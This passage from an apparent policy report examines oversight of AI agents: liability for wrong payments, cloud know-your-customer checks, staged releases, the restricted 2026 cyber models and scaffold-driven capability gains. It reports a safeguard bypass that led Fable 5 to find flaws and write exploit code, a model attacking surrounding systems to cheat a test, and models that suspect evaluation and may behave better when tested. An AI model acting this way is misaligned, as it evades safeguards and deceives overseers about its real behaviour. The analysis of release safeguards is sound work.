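Existing consumer protections may affect disputes over unauthorised transfers, whatever the bank's terms say, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*. National Law Review reports that US regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions but indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

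Liability also affects who has a reason to prevent the next mistake. A bank that must refund the €800 will invest in detection or refuse agents. If the owner bears the loss, the bank can accept agents with fewer checks, and owners, who know the least about how agents fail, must judge which ones to trust. In both cases, the companies that wrote the scaffold and trained the model lose no money directly, although they are best placed to correct the fault. The bank may never tell them about the fault, so a blocked payment can protect one customer while agents with the same configuration pay false invoices at other banks.

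### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies can also act on agents, because they control the computers that agents run on. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to verify the identity of any AI customer whose use of computing power passes a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Banks already have a similar duty to verify their clients' identities. A cloud company could also suspend a customer's access at any time, which a company that sells chips outright cannot do.

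Egan and Heim focused on the training of the most advanced models, but the same checks could reveal who is running many agents. Chan and colleagues think cloud companies could be important partners in overseeing large deployments that no model provider runs. If a criminal uses an open-weight model and rented chips to run thousands of agents, the cloud company may be the only business that knows the customer and can stop all the agents at once.

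The threshold determines which operators the checks cover. Suppose one rented AI chip can run the model for 50 agents at a time, and the checks apply to customers who rent at least 100 chips. An operator with 10,000 agents would need 200 chips and have to prove their identity, but one with 1,000 agents would need only 20 chips and would not. A single assistant needs a fiftieth of a chip, and if its model can run on the owner's laptop, no cloud company is involved. Lowering the threshold to one chip would extend the checks to students and small businesses, but still not to assistants that run on laptops.

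Many agents use an outside model, so the heavy computation happens at the model provider and the operator rents only an ordinary server for the scaffold. Even thousands of such agents might not use enough computing power for the cloud company to notice, though the model provider would receive their prompts.

A customer check also identifies the customer without showing what the customer's agents are doing. A start-up that hosts 2,000 invoice assistants would pass the check honestly, and the cloud company would learn nothing about the assistant that paid the thief. These checks are therefore better suited to finding the person behind a large criminal operation than to preventing accidents.

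### Surveillance, concentration and exclusion

People who never use an agent lose some privacy when a website checks for agents, because the website has to examine all its visitors to find a few agents. The script that records an agent's typing also records how every customer types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Browser details can identify a device almost uniquely, which is why advertisers use them to track people.

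The checks could also give a few companies power over which agents people can use. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, so a change to its list of acceptable agents could affect a large part of the web. Banks that offer their own assistants have an interest in finding outside ones unsafe. Blocking agents that move savings can also cost customers money. A customer with $10,000 earns $10 a year at 0.1% interest and $330 at 3.3%.

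The checks will exclude some people who are not using an agent. A blind person who navigates by keyboard produces no mouse movements, and Wang and colleagues found that the absence of mouse movements was one of the strongest signs of an agent. Their sample consisted of students, so it does not show how often a classifier would mistake blind people for agents. A disabled person might also depend on an agent to use a website that is otherwise inaccessible to them, and a website that correctly detects the agent and refuses it would shut that person out.

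Free certificates for people who run their own agents could reduce exclusion, but only if services accept them. In the United States, that may depend on a federal rule on access to financial data. The version issued in October 2024 required banks to share a customer's data, free of charge, with third parties the customer had authorised. A court stopped its enforcement, and National Law Review reports that a revised proposal went to the White House for review in August 2026. It is still undecided whether banks may charge and who can act as a customer's representative. High fees would favour Meta over someone running an assistant at home, even if both had valid certificates.

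Governments or industry bodies could also limit strict checks to services where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, such as bank transfers and large rentals of computing power. Most websites would then have no reason to record how visitors type. This would still miss some harm, because the agent in the matplotlib dispute needed only a GitHub account and a blog, and the assistant that forwards tax records to a stranger needs only email.

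Liability rules could encourage identification without requiring it. An owner who connected the assistant through the bank's official channel, with a €1,000 limit, might get the money back if the bank failed to enforce the limit. An owner who gave the assistant a password instead might bear the loss. National Law Review tells banks that offering customers an approved channel strengthens the argument that sharing a password outside it was unreasonable. People could still run unidentified agents, but at greater financial risk. Such rules would be fair only if the approved channel accepted agents that people run themselves. They would have little effect on criminals who do not expect to be found, so the bank would still depend on detecting those criminals' own agents.

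## Gradual expansion of access

Banks and websites encounter an agent only after a developer has released the model behind it. Under staged access, the developer lets a small group use the model first and admits more people only after seeing how their agents behave. Banks and websites then have fewer agents to deal with while the developer is still learning what can go wrong.

### From 200 employees to everyone

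A staged release is a series of gates. At each gate the developer decides who gets access, which functions to switch on, what to measure, and which results would justify opening the next gate. A plan for the invoice assistant, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Stage | Who has access | What the assistant can do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 of the developer's employees | Read invoices and draft payments | 20,000 sessions without a draft to a wrong account |
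| 2 | 20 companies under contract | Pay known suppliers up to €100 | 500,000 sessions, with a cause found for every wrong payment |
| 3 | 10,000 paying customers | Pay known suppliers up to €1,000 | Three months with less than one wrong payment per 100,000 sessions |
| 4 | Everyone, including users of third-party frameworks | Pay any supplier the owner approves | |

The plan also needs rules for stopping. After two wrong payments with the same cause, the developer might pause the expansion, keeping current users but admitting no new ones. If a thief found a message that reliably made the assistant pay him, the developer might withdraw the assistant from everyone. Writing these rules before launch helps because afterwards each week of delay costs sales, and the people in charge may find reasons to think the two wrong payments were unrelated.

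A staged rollout limits damage even if nobody learns anything from the early stages. If the assistant pays a wrong account in 1 of 100,000 sessions, the second stage would produce about five wrong payments of up to €100 each. Going straight to 5 million sessions with a €1,000 limit would produce about 50 wrong payments of up to €1,000 each. Stages also allow the fault to be repaired before the next expansion, but only if someone notices it.

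In AI, gradual release goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes between February and November 2019. OpenAI started with the smallest because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not withdraw a version after releasing it, because anyone could download and keep a copy. The models that companies released in stages in 2026 run on the provider's servers, so the provider can also withdraw access.

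### The chance of seeing a rare failure

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A failure that occurs in 1 of 100,000 sessions has an 18% chance of occurring at least once in the 20,000 sessions of the first stage, so the developer would most likely not see it and would move on to the second stage. Over the 500,000 sessions of that stage, the chance is 99%.

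The developer can act only on failures it learns about. Suppose it can see 30% of the sessions, because the others run under zero-retention contracts or through resellers, and that someone notices half of the failures in the sessions it can see. The developer then learns about 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of failures, and the chance that it learns about at least one is 1 − *e* to the power −0.15*pn*.

| Sessions in the stage | Chance of learning of the failure if someone notices every case | Chance if someone notices 15% of cases |
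|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18% | 3% |
| 500,000 | 99% | 53% |
| 2 million | Over 99.9% | 95% |

On average, nearly seven failures happen by the time anyone notices one. Staff may also blame the first reported wrong payment on the owner's carelessness and investigate only after a second report. In that case, the probability that the 500,000 sessions lead to an investigation is 17%.

A stage with no known failures is also weaker evidence of a low failure rate when some failures go undetected. If 15% of failures are detected, 500,000 sessions without a known failure are only as informative as 75,000 sessions in which every failure would be detected. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 25,000 sessions. At that rate, the next 5 million sessions would include about 200 failures.

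Doubling the share of sessions the developer can see helps as much as doubling the number of sessions in a stage. If the developer could see 60% of sessions instead of 30%, its chance of learning of the failure in 500,000 sessions would rise from 53% to 78%. Anthropic sought better visibility into the use of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, by requiring 30 days' retention of customer data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company wanted to study attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and that the policy had "real costs" with customers.

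Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later exception to 30-day data retention, the default for Anthropic's most restricted models. Eligible security customers who already had a zero-retention contract can keep it for now. Anthropic plans to replace this exception with automated monitoring of data that stays on the customer's own systems.

### Why the first users mislead

The figures above assume that early sessions resemble later ones. Suppose the assistant fails only in one configuration, perhaps one with a year of memory and a particular accounting tool, and that it fails in 1 of 1,000 sessions there. If that configuration makes up 1% of general use, the overall failure rate is again 1 in 100,000. But if it makes up 0.01% of early sessions, 500,000 early sessions include only 50 that use it. The chance that the failure occurs in any of those 50 is about 5%, so even a developer who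 can see everything would probably not find it.

Vetting further limits what a gradual rollout can reveal about misuse. A developer worried about criminals will admit companies it trusts, which are the customers least likely to try what a criminal would try. These customers can show whether the model is useful and whether its safeguards obstruct honest work, but they provide almost no evidence of how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. To get that evidence, the developer has to pay testers to attack the model.

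Some failures take longer to appear than a stage lasts. A false account number in the assistant's memory does no harm until the supplier's next invoice arrives, which could be three months later. People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. A two-week stage would therefore mostly show how they use an unfamiliar assistant.

Other failures appear only when there are many agents. If a fault occurs only when two assistants of the same kind exchange messages, admitting 1% of the eventual users creates about 0.01% of the eventual pairs. A group of 20 companies is also too small to show what happens when a million assistants move their owners' savings on the same morning. Thieves have less reason to write messages aimed at an assistant that few people use, so attacks will tend to increase after the rollout is complete. By then, someone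 may also have published a scaffold that makes the model more capable than it was at any stage.

A developer could reduce these errors by admitting a random sample of ordinary customers alongside its chosen partners, and by keeping some early users on the model for months before the final expansion. Random admission makes sense for an invoice assistant with a €100 limit, but less so for a model that can break into computers, because a random sample of customers would include some criminals.

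### The releases of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restricted access to new models because the models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Model | First access | Later access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, early April | About 150 more, announced 2 June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A small number of partners, 9 June | Closed 12 June; reopened to some US organisations after 26 June |
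| Claude Fable 5 | General public, 9 June | Closed 12 June; reopened 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners, 26 June | Wider release planned for the following weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, announced 1 September | Customers of a vetted programme to follow |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cybersecurity teams, 30 September | Everyone, 13 October |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Some vetted customers, 5 November | All approved customers in the same programme, planned for the following weeks |
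| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable for everyone and Mythos by application, 9 November | |

Claude Mythos Preview had the longest limited-access stage. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, who were to use the model to find flaws in important software before attackers did. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The model found flaws faster than people could confirm, report and repair them.

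In response, Anthropic began to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and it chose many of the new partners from industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It did not yet open the model to the public. The lessons behind these changes were about how useful the model was to experts. The June announcement gives no count of misuse or of accidents caused by the partners' agents, so outsiders cannot tell how safely those agents worked.

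On 2 June Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such capabilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and with Fable 5 it gave up much of the precision, which partly reconciles the release with the earlier statement. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, with a wider margin than in any earlier release.

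### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which the public could use, has strong safeguards, including classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to vetted partners. A member of the public who found a general way past Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had access to much of what the partners could use.

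Researchers at Amazon found a prompt that got past the safeguards and led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after the release. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone.

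Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify a recall. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, closing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders had little to check it against because the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

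Anthropic changed the release in response to the episode by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

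Fable 5's weakness became known after the public launch, although testers inside and outside Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Amazon was one of the original Glasswing partners. If Anthropic had given the partners the public version, with its classifiers, a few weeks before everyone else, Amazon's researchers might have reported the same technique while few people could use it. The partners did have early access to a similar model, Mythos Preview, but it did not have the safeguards that failed.

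### What the later stages changed

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, at the government's request. The company's classifiers could pause a reply while a larger model checked the conversation. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wanted to learn whether legitimate users could still finish their normal work and whether the safeguards held back misuse. Trusted partners can answer the first question. For the second, OpenAI relied more on automated attempts to find prompts that would defeat the safeguards, which used over 700,000 GPU hours, and on outside experts it hired to try the same.

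The announcement came before the preview had produced any results. It promised a wide release "in the coming weeks" without naming a result that would delay it, so the stated plan gave the preview an expected length but no condition for ending it. TechCentral reported that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the partners resembled later customers.

OpenAI made the important decisions about GPT-6 Astra before any customer had access. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its safety framework's rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused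 internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September.

During the delay, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and a tempting way to cheat by attacking surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. These improvements came from internal tests and from an accident during one of them, so they support delaying a release more than releasing it in stages.

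OpenAI then planned to make Astra widely available but to give its advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to customers of Daybreak Blue, its vetted programme for defenders. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

One of Astra's safeguards is a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. It affects third-party frameworks in particular, because users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, whereas for agents that call the model through the API, the task stops. A false alarm could therefore stop the invoice assistant between ordering a payment and recording it. Unless the scaffold checks the bank account, the next session might pay the same invoice again.

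Google's limited stage for Gemini 4 Argon was much shorter. It began on 30 September with members of Google's Fairwind programme, which Fortune (2026) describes as open to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that partners could not resell or share their access. Without that rule, the developer would lose track of who had access.

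BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that Google said it would use the testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards. Schenck's (2026) *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google would widen access once it considered the model robust enough. Google also announced that early testing had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's (2026) *Gemini 4 Argon* announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google therefore had 13 days to make and test any changes in response to the first Fairwind users. A failure that builds up in an agent's memory over a month could not have appeared in that time.

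OpenAI released its next restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that it went to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attacks on clients' systems. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer in that tier. Most customers are therefore one generation behind, and OpenAI has had months to monitor a model before the larger group receives it.

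Four days later Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again a single model with two sets of safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone, and organisations in security and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Business customers outside the vetted programmes can also use Mythos 5.2, but only inside a product that scans code for flaws, so they cannot direct the model at other work.

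Anthropic had also relaxed the public version's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's own products. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but a count of blocked requests cannot show whether the classifiers also let through more harmful requests.

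Fable 5.2 also illustrates why tests cannot replace a limited stage of release. It and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it could pass every test before release, and its first ordinary users would be the first to see how it behaves without that suspicion.

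### Closing a hosted model

The June order showed how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day. Withdrawal works even for agents whose scaffold and memory the provider cannot see, such as an OpenClaw assistant on its owner's machine, because they depend on the provider's model. A developer cannot shut down or recall copies of an open-weight model.

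Anthropic could close Fable 5 to everyone within hours, but not to foreign nationals alone, because it did not know which users were foreign nationals. This is harder to determine for agents than for people who chat with a model. If the start-up had run its 2,000 invoice assistants on Fable 5 under one API key, Anthropic could not have told which customers were foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that companies might have to control access even where internal tools or autonomous agents pass requests on to a restricted model. A developer that wants to withdraw access from only some users has to be able to identify them before an emergency.

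Withdrawal also does not undo what an agent has already done. Its payments have still been made, and any false account number stays in the assistant's memory. If the scaffold switches to another model when Fable 5 is withdrawn, the new model reads its predecessor's notes and uses tools that the owner chose for that predecessor. This combination may never have passed a test. Anthropic's other models remained available in June, so operators could switch immediately.

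The same thing happens on a small scale whenever Fable's classifiers block a request. Anthropic passes the request to a different Claude model and notifies the user. A person in a chat can take the change of model into account, but an unattended agent may continue a session in which two models have each done part of the work, and its owner may never see the notice.

Because a full shutdown harms honest users, developers need a way to decide which findings justify one. After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for techniques that defeat a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates a technique on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique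 would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same.

The scale could serve as a rule for when to pause or withdraw a model, the kind of rule that the invoice assistant's developer should write in advance. Anthropic has not yet said what score would lead it to do either. For the most severe class, such as a technique that attackers are using to cripple power grids, it promises only to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures at once. The scale also covers only deliberate misuse, so it would not help a developer decide what to do about an assistant that accidentally pays the wrong accounts.

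### Customers chosen by government

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government review of the most capable models. TechCentral, carrying a Reuters report, wrote that developers would offer their models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. According to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, the 30 days come before public release. On that account, the review could happen during the limited stage and use what the first customers had found. Engadget also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had been giving the government early access before the order, with Meta the only holdout.

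The GPT-5.6 preview went further than a review. NDTV Profit reported that there would be 20 partners and that the government had approved their names, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". All the partners had to be based in the United States, but The New Indian Express reported that their employees overseas could use the models. Unlike the Fable 5 order, the preview apparently did not exclude people by nationality.

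OpenAI took part voluntarily, but the government had forced a competitor to close its best models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had reason to expect trouble if it refused. The government's wording at the end of that dispute also suggested that it was doing more than giving advice. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

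Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government picking the customers. OpenAI objected that the process kept its best tools from developers, defenders and partners abroad. A company on the list can repair its software or build its products weeks before a competitor that is not on it. Officials who choose the companies could reward friendly ones and punish others. Some people already suspected political motives in the order against Anthropic, which had angered the administration by refusing to let its technology be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without published criteria, neither the government nor its critics can show whether such suspicions are justified.

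Having officials choose the first users also does not make those users more typical. A group of twenty approved American organisations will not include, for example, a small foreign business whose assistant has a year of memory and uses an unusual accounting tool.

Defenders of the government's role can reply that someone has to choose the first customers, and that companies choose too. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI was then about to limit a new model to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted itself. A company also has a commercial reason to favour its largest customers, while much of the harm from a bad choice would fall on outsiders. Officials say they want to identify dangers such as cyberattacks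 and military misuse before a model spreads. They may know from intelligence sources that an apparently ordinary applicant works for a hostile state, something OpenAI could not find out.

This reply is a stronger argument for government testing and a right to object to particular customers than for a list that officials approve name by name. The government could publish the conditions for customers, let the developer apply them, and veto an applicant only for reasons a court could review. That would still let officials use secret intelligence but leave less room for favouritism. Anthropic, which opposed the June order, supports a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

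Some security researchers object to restricted access regardless of who selects the users. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a report that these researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their objection becomes stronger the longer access stays limited. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced tools to defend themselves, but by then it had announced access for about 200.

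## Capability gains from scaffolds built after release

At each gate in a staged release, the developer judges the model with the scaffolds available at the time, but other people keep improving scaffolds afterwards. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can forge an invoice that fools a company's accountant. The model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the developer opens access to everyone. Two months later, a hobbyist publishes a scaffold that drafts 20 invoices and picks the most convincing one. If the drafts succeed or fail independently and the scaffold always recognises a good one, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, with no change to the model.

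Real scaffolds choose less well than this one, so the seriousness of the problem depends on how much they add in practice.

### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed post-training enhancements, which improve a model after its initial training by giving it tools or better prompts, wrapping it in a scaffold, choosing among several of its answers, or fine-tuning it on better data.

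Published results for these techniques are hard to compare, because five points on a maths test may represent more progress than five points on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*. If a model without the enhancement would need training computation *C*′ to reach the higher score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

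In a 2021 experiment with mathematical word problems, a model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, chose one. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters did better than a model with 175 billion parameters working alone. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method improved results by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the second model took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before.

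Often no larger model has exactly the same score as the improved model, so the equivalent increase in training compute has to be estimated. In another maths experiment, better feedback for the model that chose the solutions raised the score by 8 points, while 200 times more training compute had raised it by 20. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the better feedback had the same effect as increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

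Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, not counting human labor. Scaffolds needed no further training. One scaffold explored many possible solutions to a programming problem and learned from failed attempts. GPT-3.5 with this scaffold outperformed GPT-4 with basic prompting, but used about 80 times the usual computation per problem.

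These figures describe models that are now obsolete. Davidson and colleagues reviewed other researchers' results rather than running experiments, and those researchers may have chosen benchmarks that favored their methods. Some of the larger models had also received too little training for their size, which made the enhancements look better by comparison. The unit cannot be applied to many agents. A model without tools cannot browse the web however long its developer trains it, so *C*′ does not exist.

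### Gains from the provider's own settings

Some of the largest recent differences come from settings that the model's own provider designed. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks, tests agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the agent must work out by playing. It ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, or scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the history when it grows too long. The table gives scores and total costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

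| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as wide when both use the maximum setting. The better harness was also cheaper, so users would not have to pay extra for this gain.

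OpenAI had already found the cause while studying GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

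OpenAI trains its models with both settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so these gains were available before release. A developer that tests its model in its own product would include them. An outside tester that uses the same simple scaffold for every company's model might not, and its score could then far underestimate what a customer could do with the model.

A provider's own scaffold does not always help this much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software benchmark in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. METR found no such advantage for the same model on METR's own tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Claude Code produced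 a longer time horizon than a simple loop of actions and results in 50.7% of statistical resamples. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. METR cautions that its connections to the two products were rough and that both products normally have a person checking the work.

### One outsider with three companies' models

An outsider can also build a system that no developer would have tested. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land built alone, with AI help, for an earlier ARC Prize benchmark. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid.

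Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts treat the grids as text, some as images, and others write a program that transforms them. If the early answers match, the system skips the more expensive attempts. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning side by side, and each picks two answers. The system uses its two permitted guesses on the answers with the most support. Comparing the reasoning helps because most candidates often contain the same mistake on the hardest tasks.

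In February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% for Land's system. GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9%, and Opus 4.5 alone had scored 37.6%. Gemini 3 Pro had an entry at 54.0%, but it used a different outside scaffold, built by the company Poetiq. Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone and cost about 20 times as much per task ($38.99 compared with $1.90).

Land developed the design on earlier models and switched to newer ones in December 2025, so most of the scaffold was ready when those models arrived. Each developer could have tested its own model thoroughly and still missed the combination. OpenAI would not have found it by searching stored traffic from the official test, because ARC Prize used a zero-retention setting. Land has published his code, so anyone can now adapt it. The extra cost might deter a company with millions of routine tasks, but $39 is a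 small expense for a thief who expects €800 from a false invoice.

Fraud is very different from grid puzzles, and nobody knows whether the same method would add 20 points on fraud tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides broader evidence from software engineering. AISI compared the best models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outsiders had built. The outsiders' advantage was largest in late 2024, when their scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For much of the period, even a new generation of models in the minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agents. A developer that relied on the minimal scaffold could therefore have underestimated its model by more than a generation.

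### Whether newer models leave less to gain

AISI's latest results showed signs that the gap was closing, though it could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or outsiders had not yet caught up with the newest models. If scaffolds have become less useful, one plausible reason is that developers now train models to do what scaffolds once did. In 2022, for example, users had to prompt a model to reason step by step, a technique whose gain Davidson and colleagues estimated at more than ninefold on several tests. Reasoning models now do this without the prompt. Land also expects the advantage of systems like his to shrink, and reports that models released after his submission had already narrowed it at a fraction of the cost.

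*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares the gains from changing the model with those from changing the scaffold. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%. Moving Opus 4.5 to a much more elaborate scaffold raised it only to 77.6%.

In the most careful comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) point out that earlier studies rarely checked how much scores change when a test is repeated. They ran seven models on software repairs in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run with nothing changed. On a larger set, eight of the twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds were within 5 points.

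The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found no significant gain when the model was held fixed, although the amount of text processed nearly doubled. That finding is direct evidence against the assumption that scaffolds steadily improve after a model's release.

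Results for other kinds of work are mixed. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-style tasks in several languages, a model's success rate varied by up to 22.5 points across four scaffolds, including OpenClaw, but GLM-5.1's varied by less than one point. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three leading models kept the same ranking on AI research tasks in every scaffold tried. But *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment by Starace in which changing the scaffold shifted a model's score on general assistant tasks by as much as 28 points.

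Some of the widest reported gaps may come from faulty connections between a scaffold and a test. In one study that Liu and Han discuss, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Their own experiment is limited in a different way because it compared general products as shipped, whereas Land built his system for a single kind of problem and accepted a twentyfold increase in cost. The evidence suggests that another general coding scaffold would bring small gains, but it provides little information about a scaffold built for one dangerous task.

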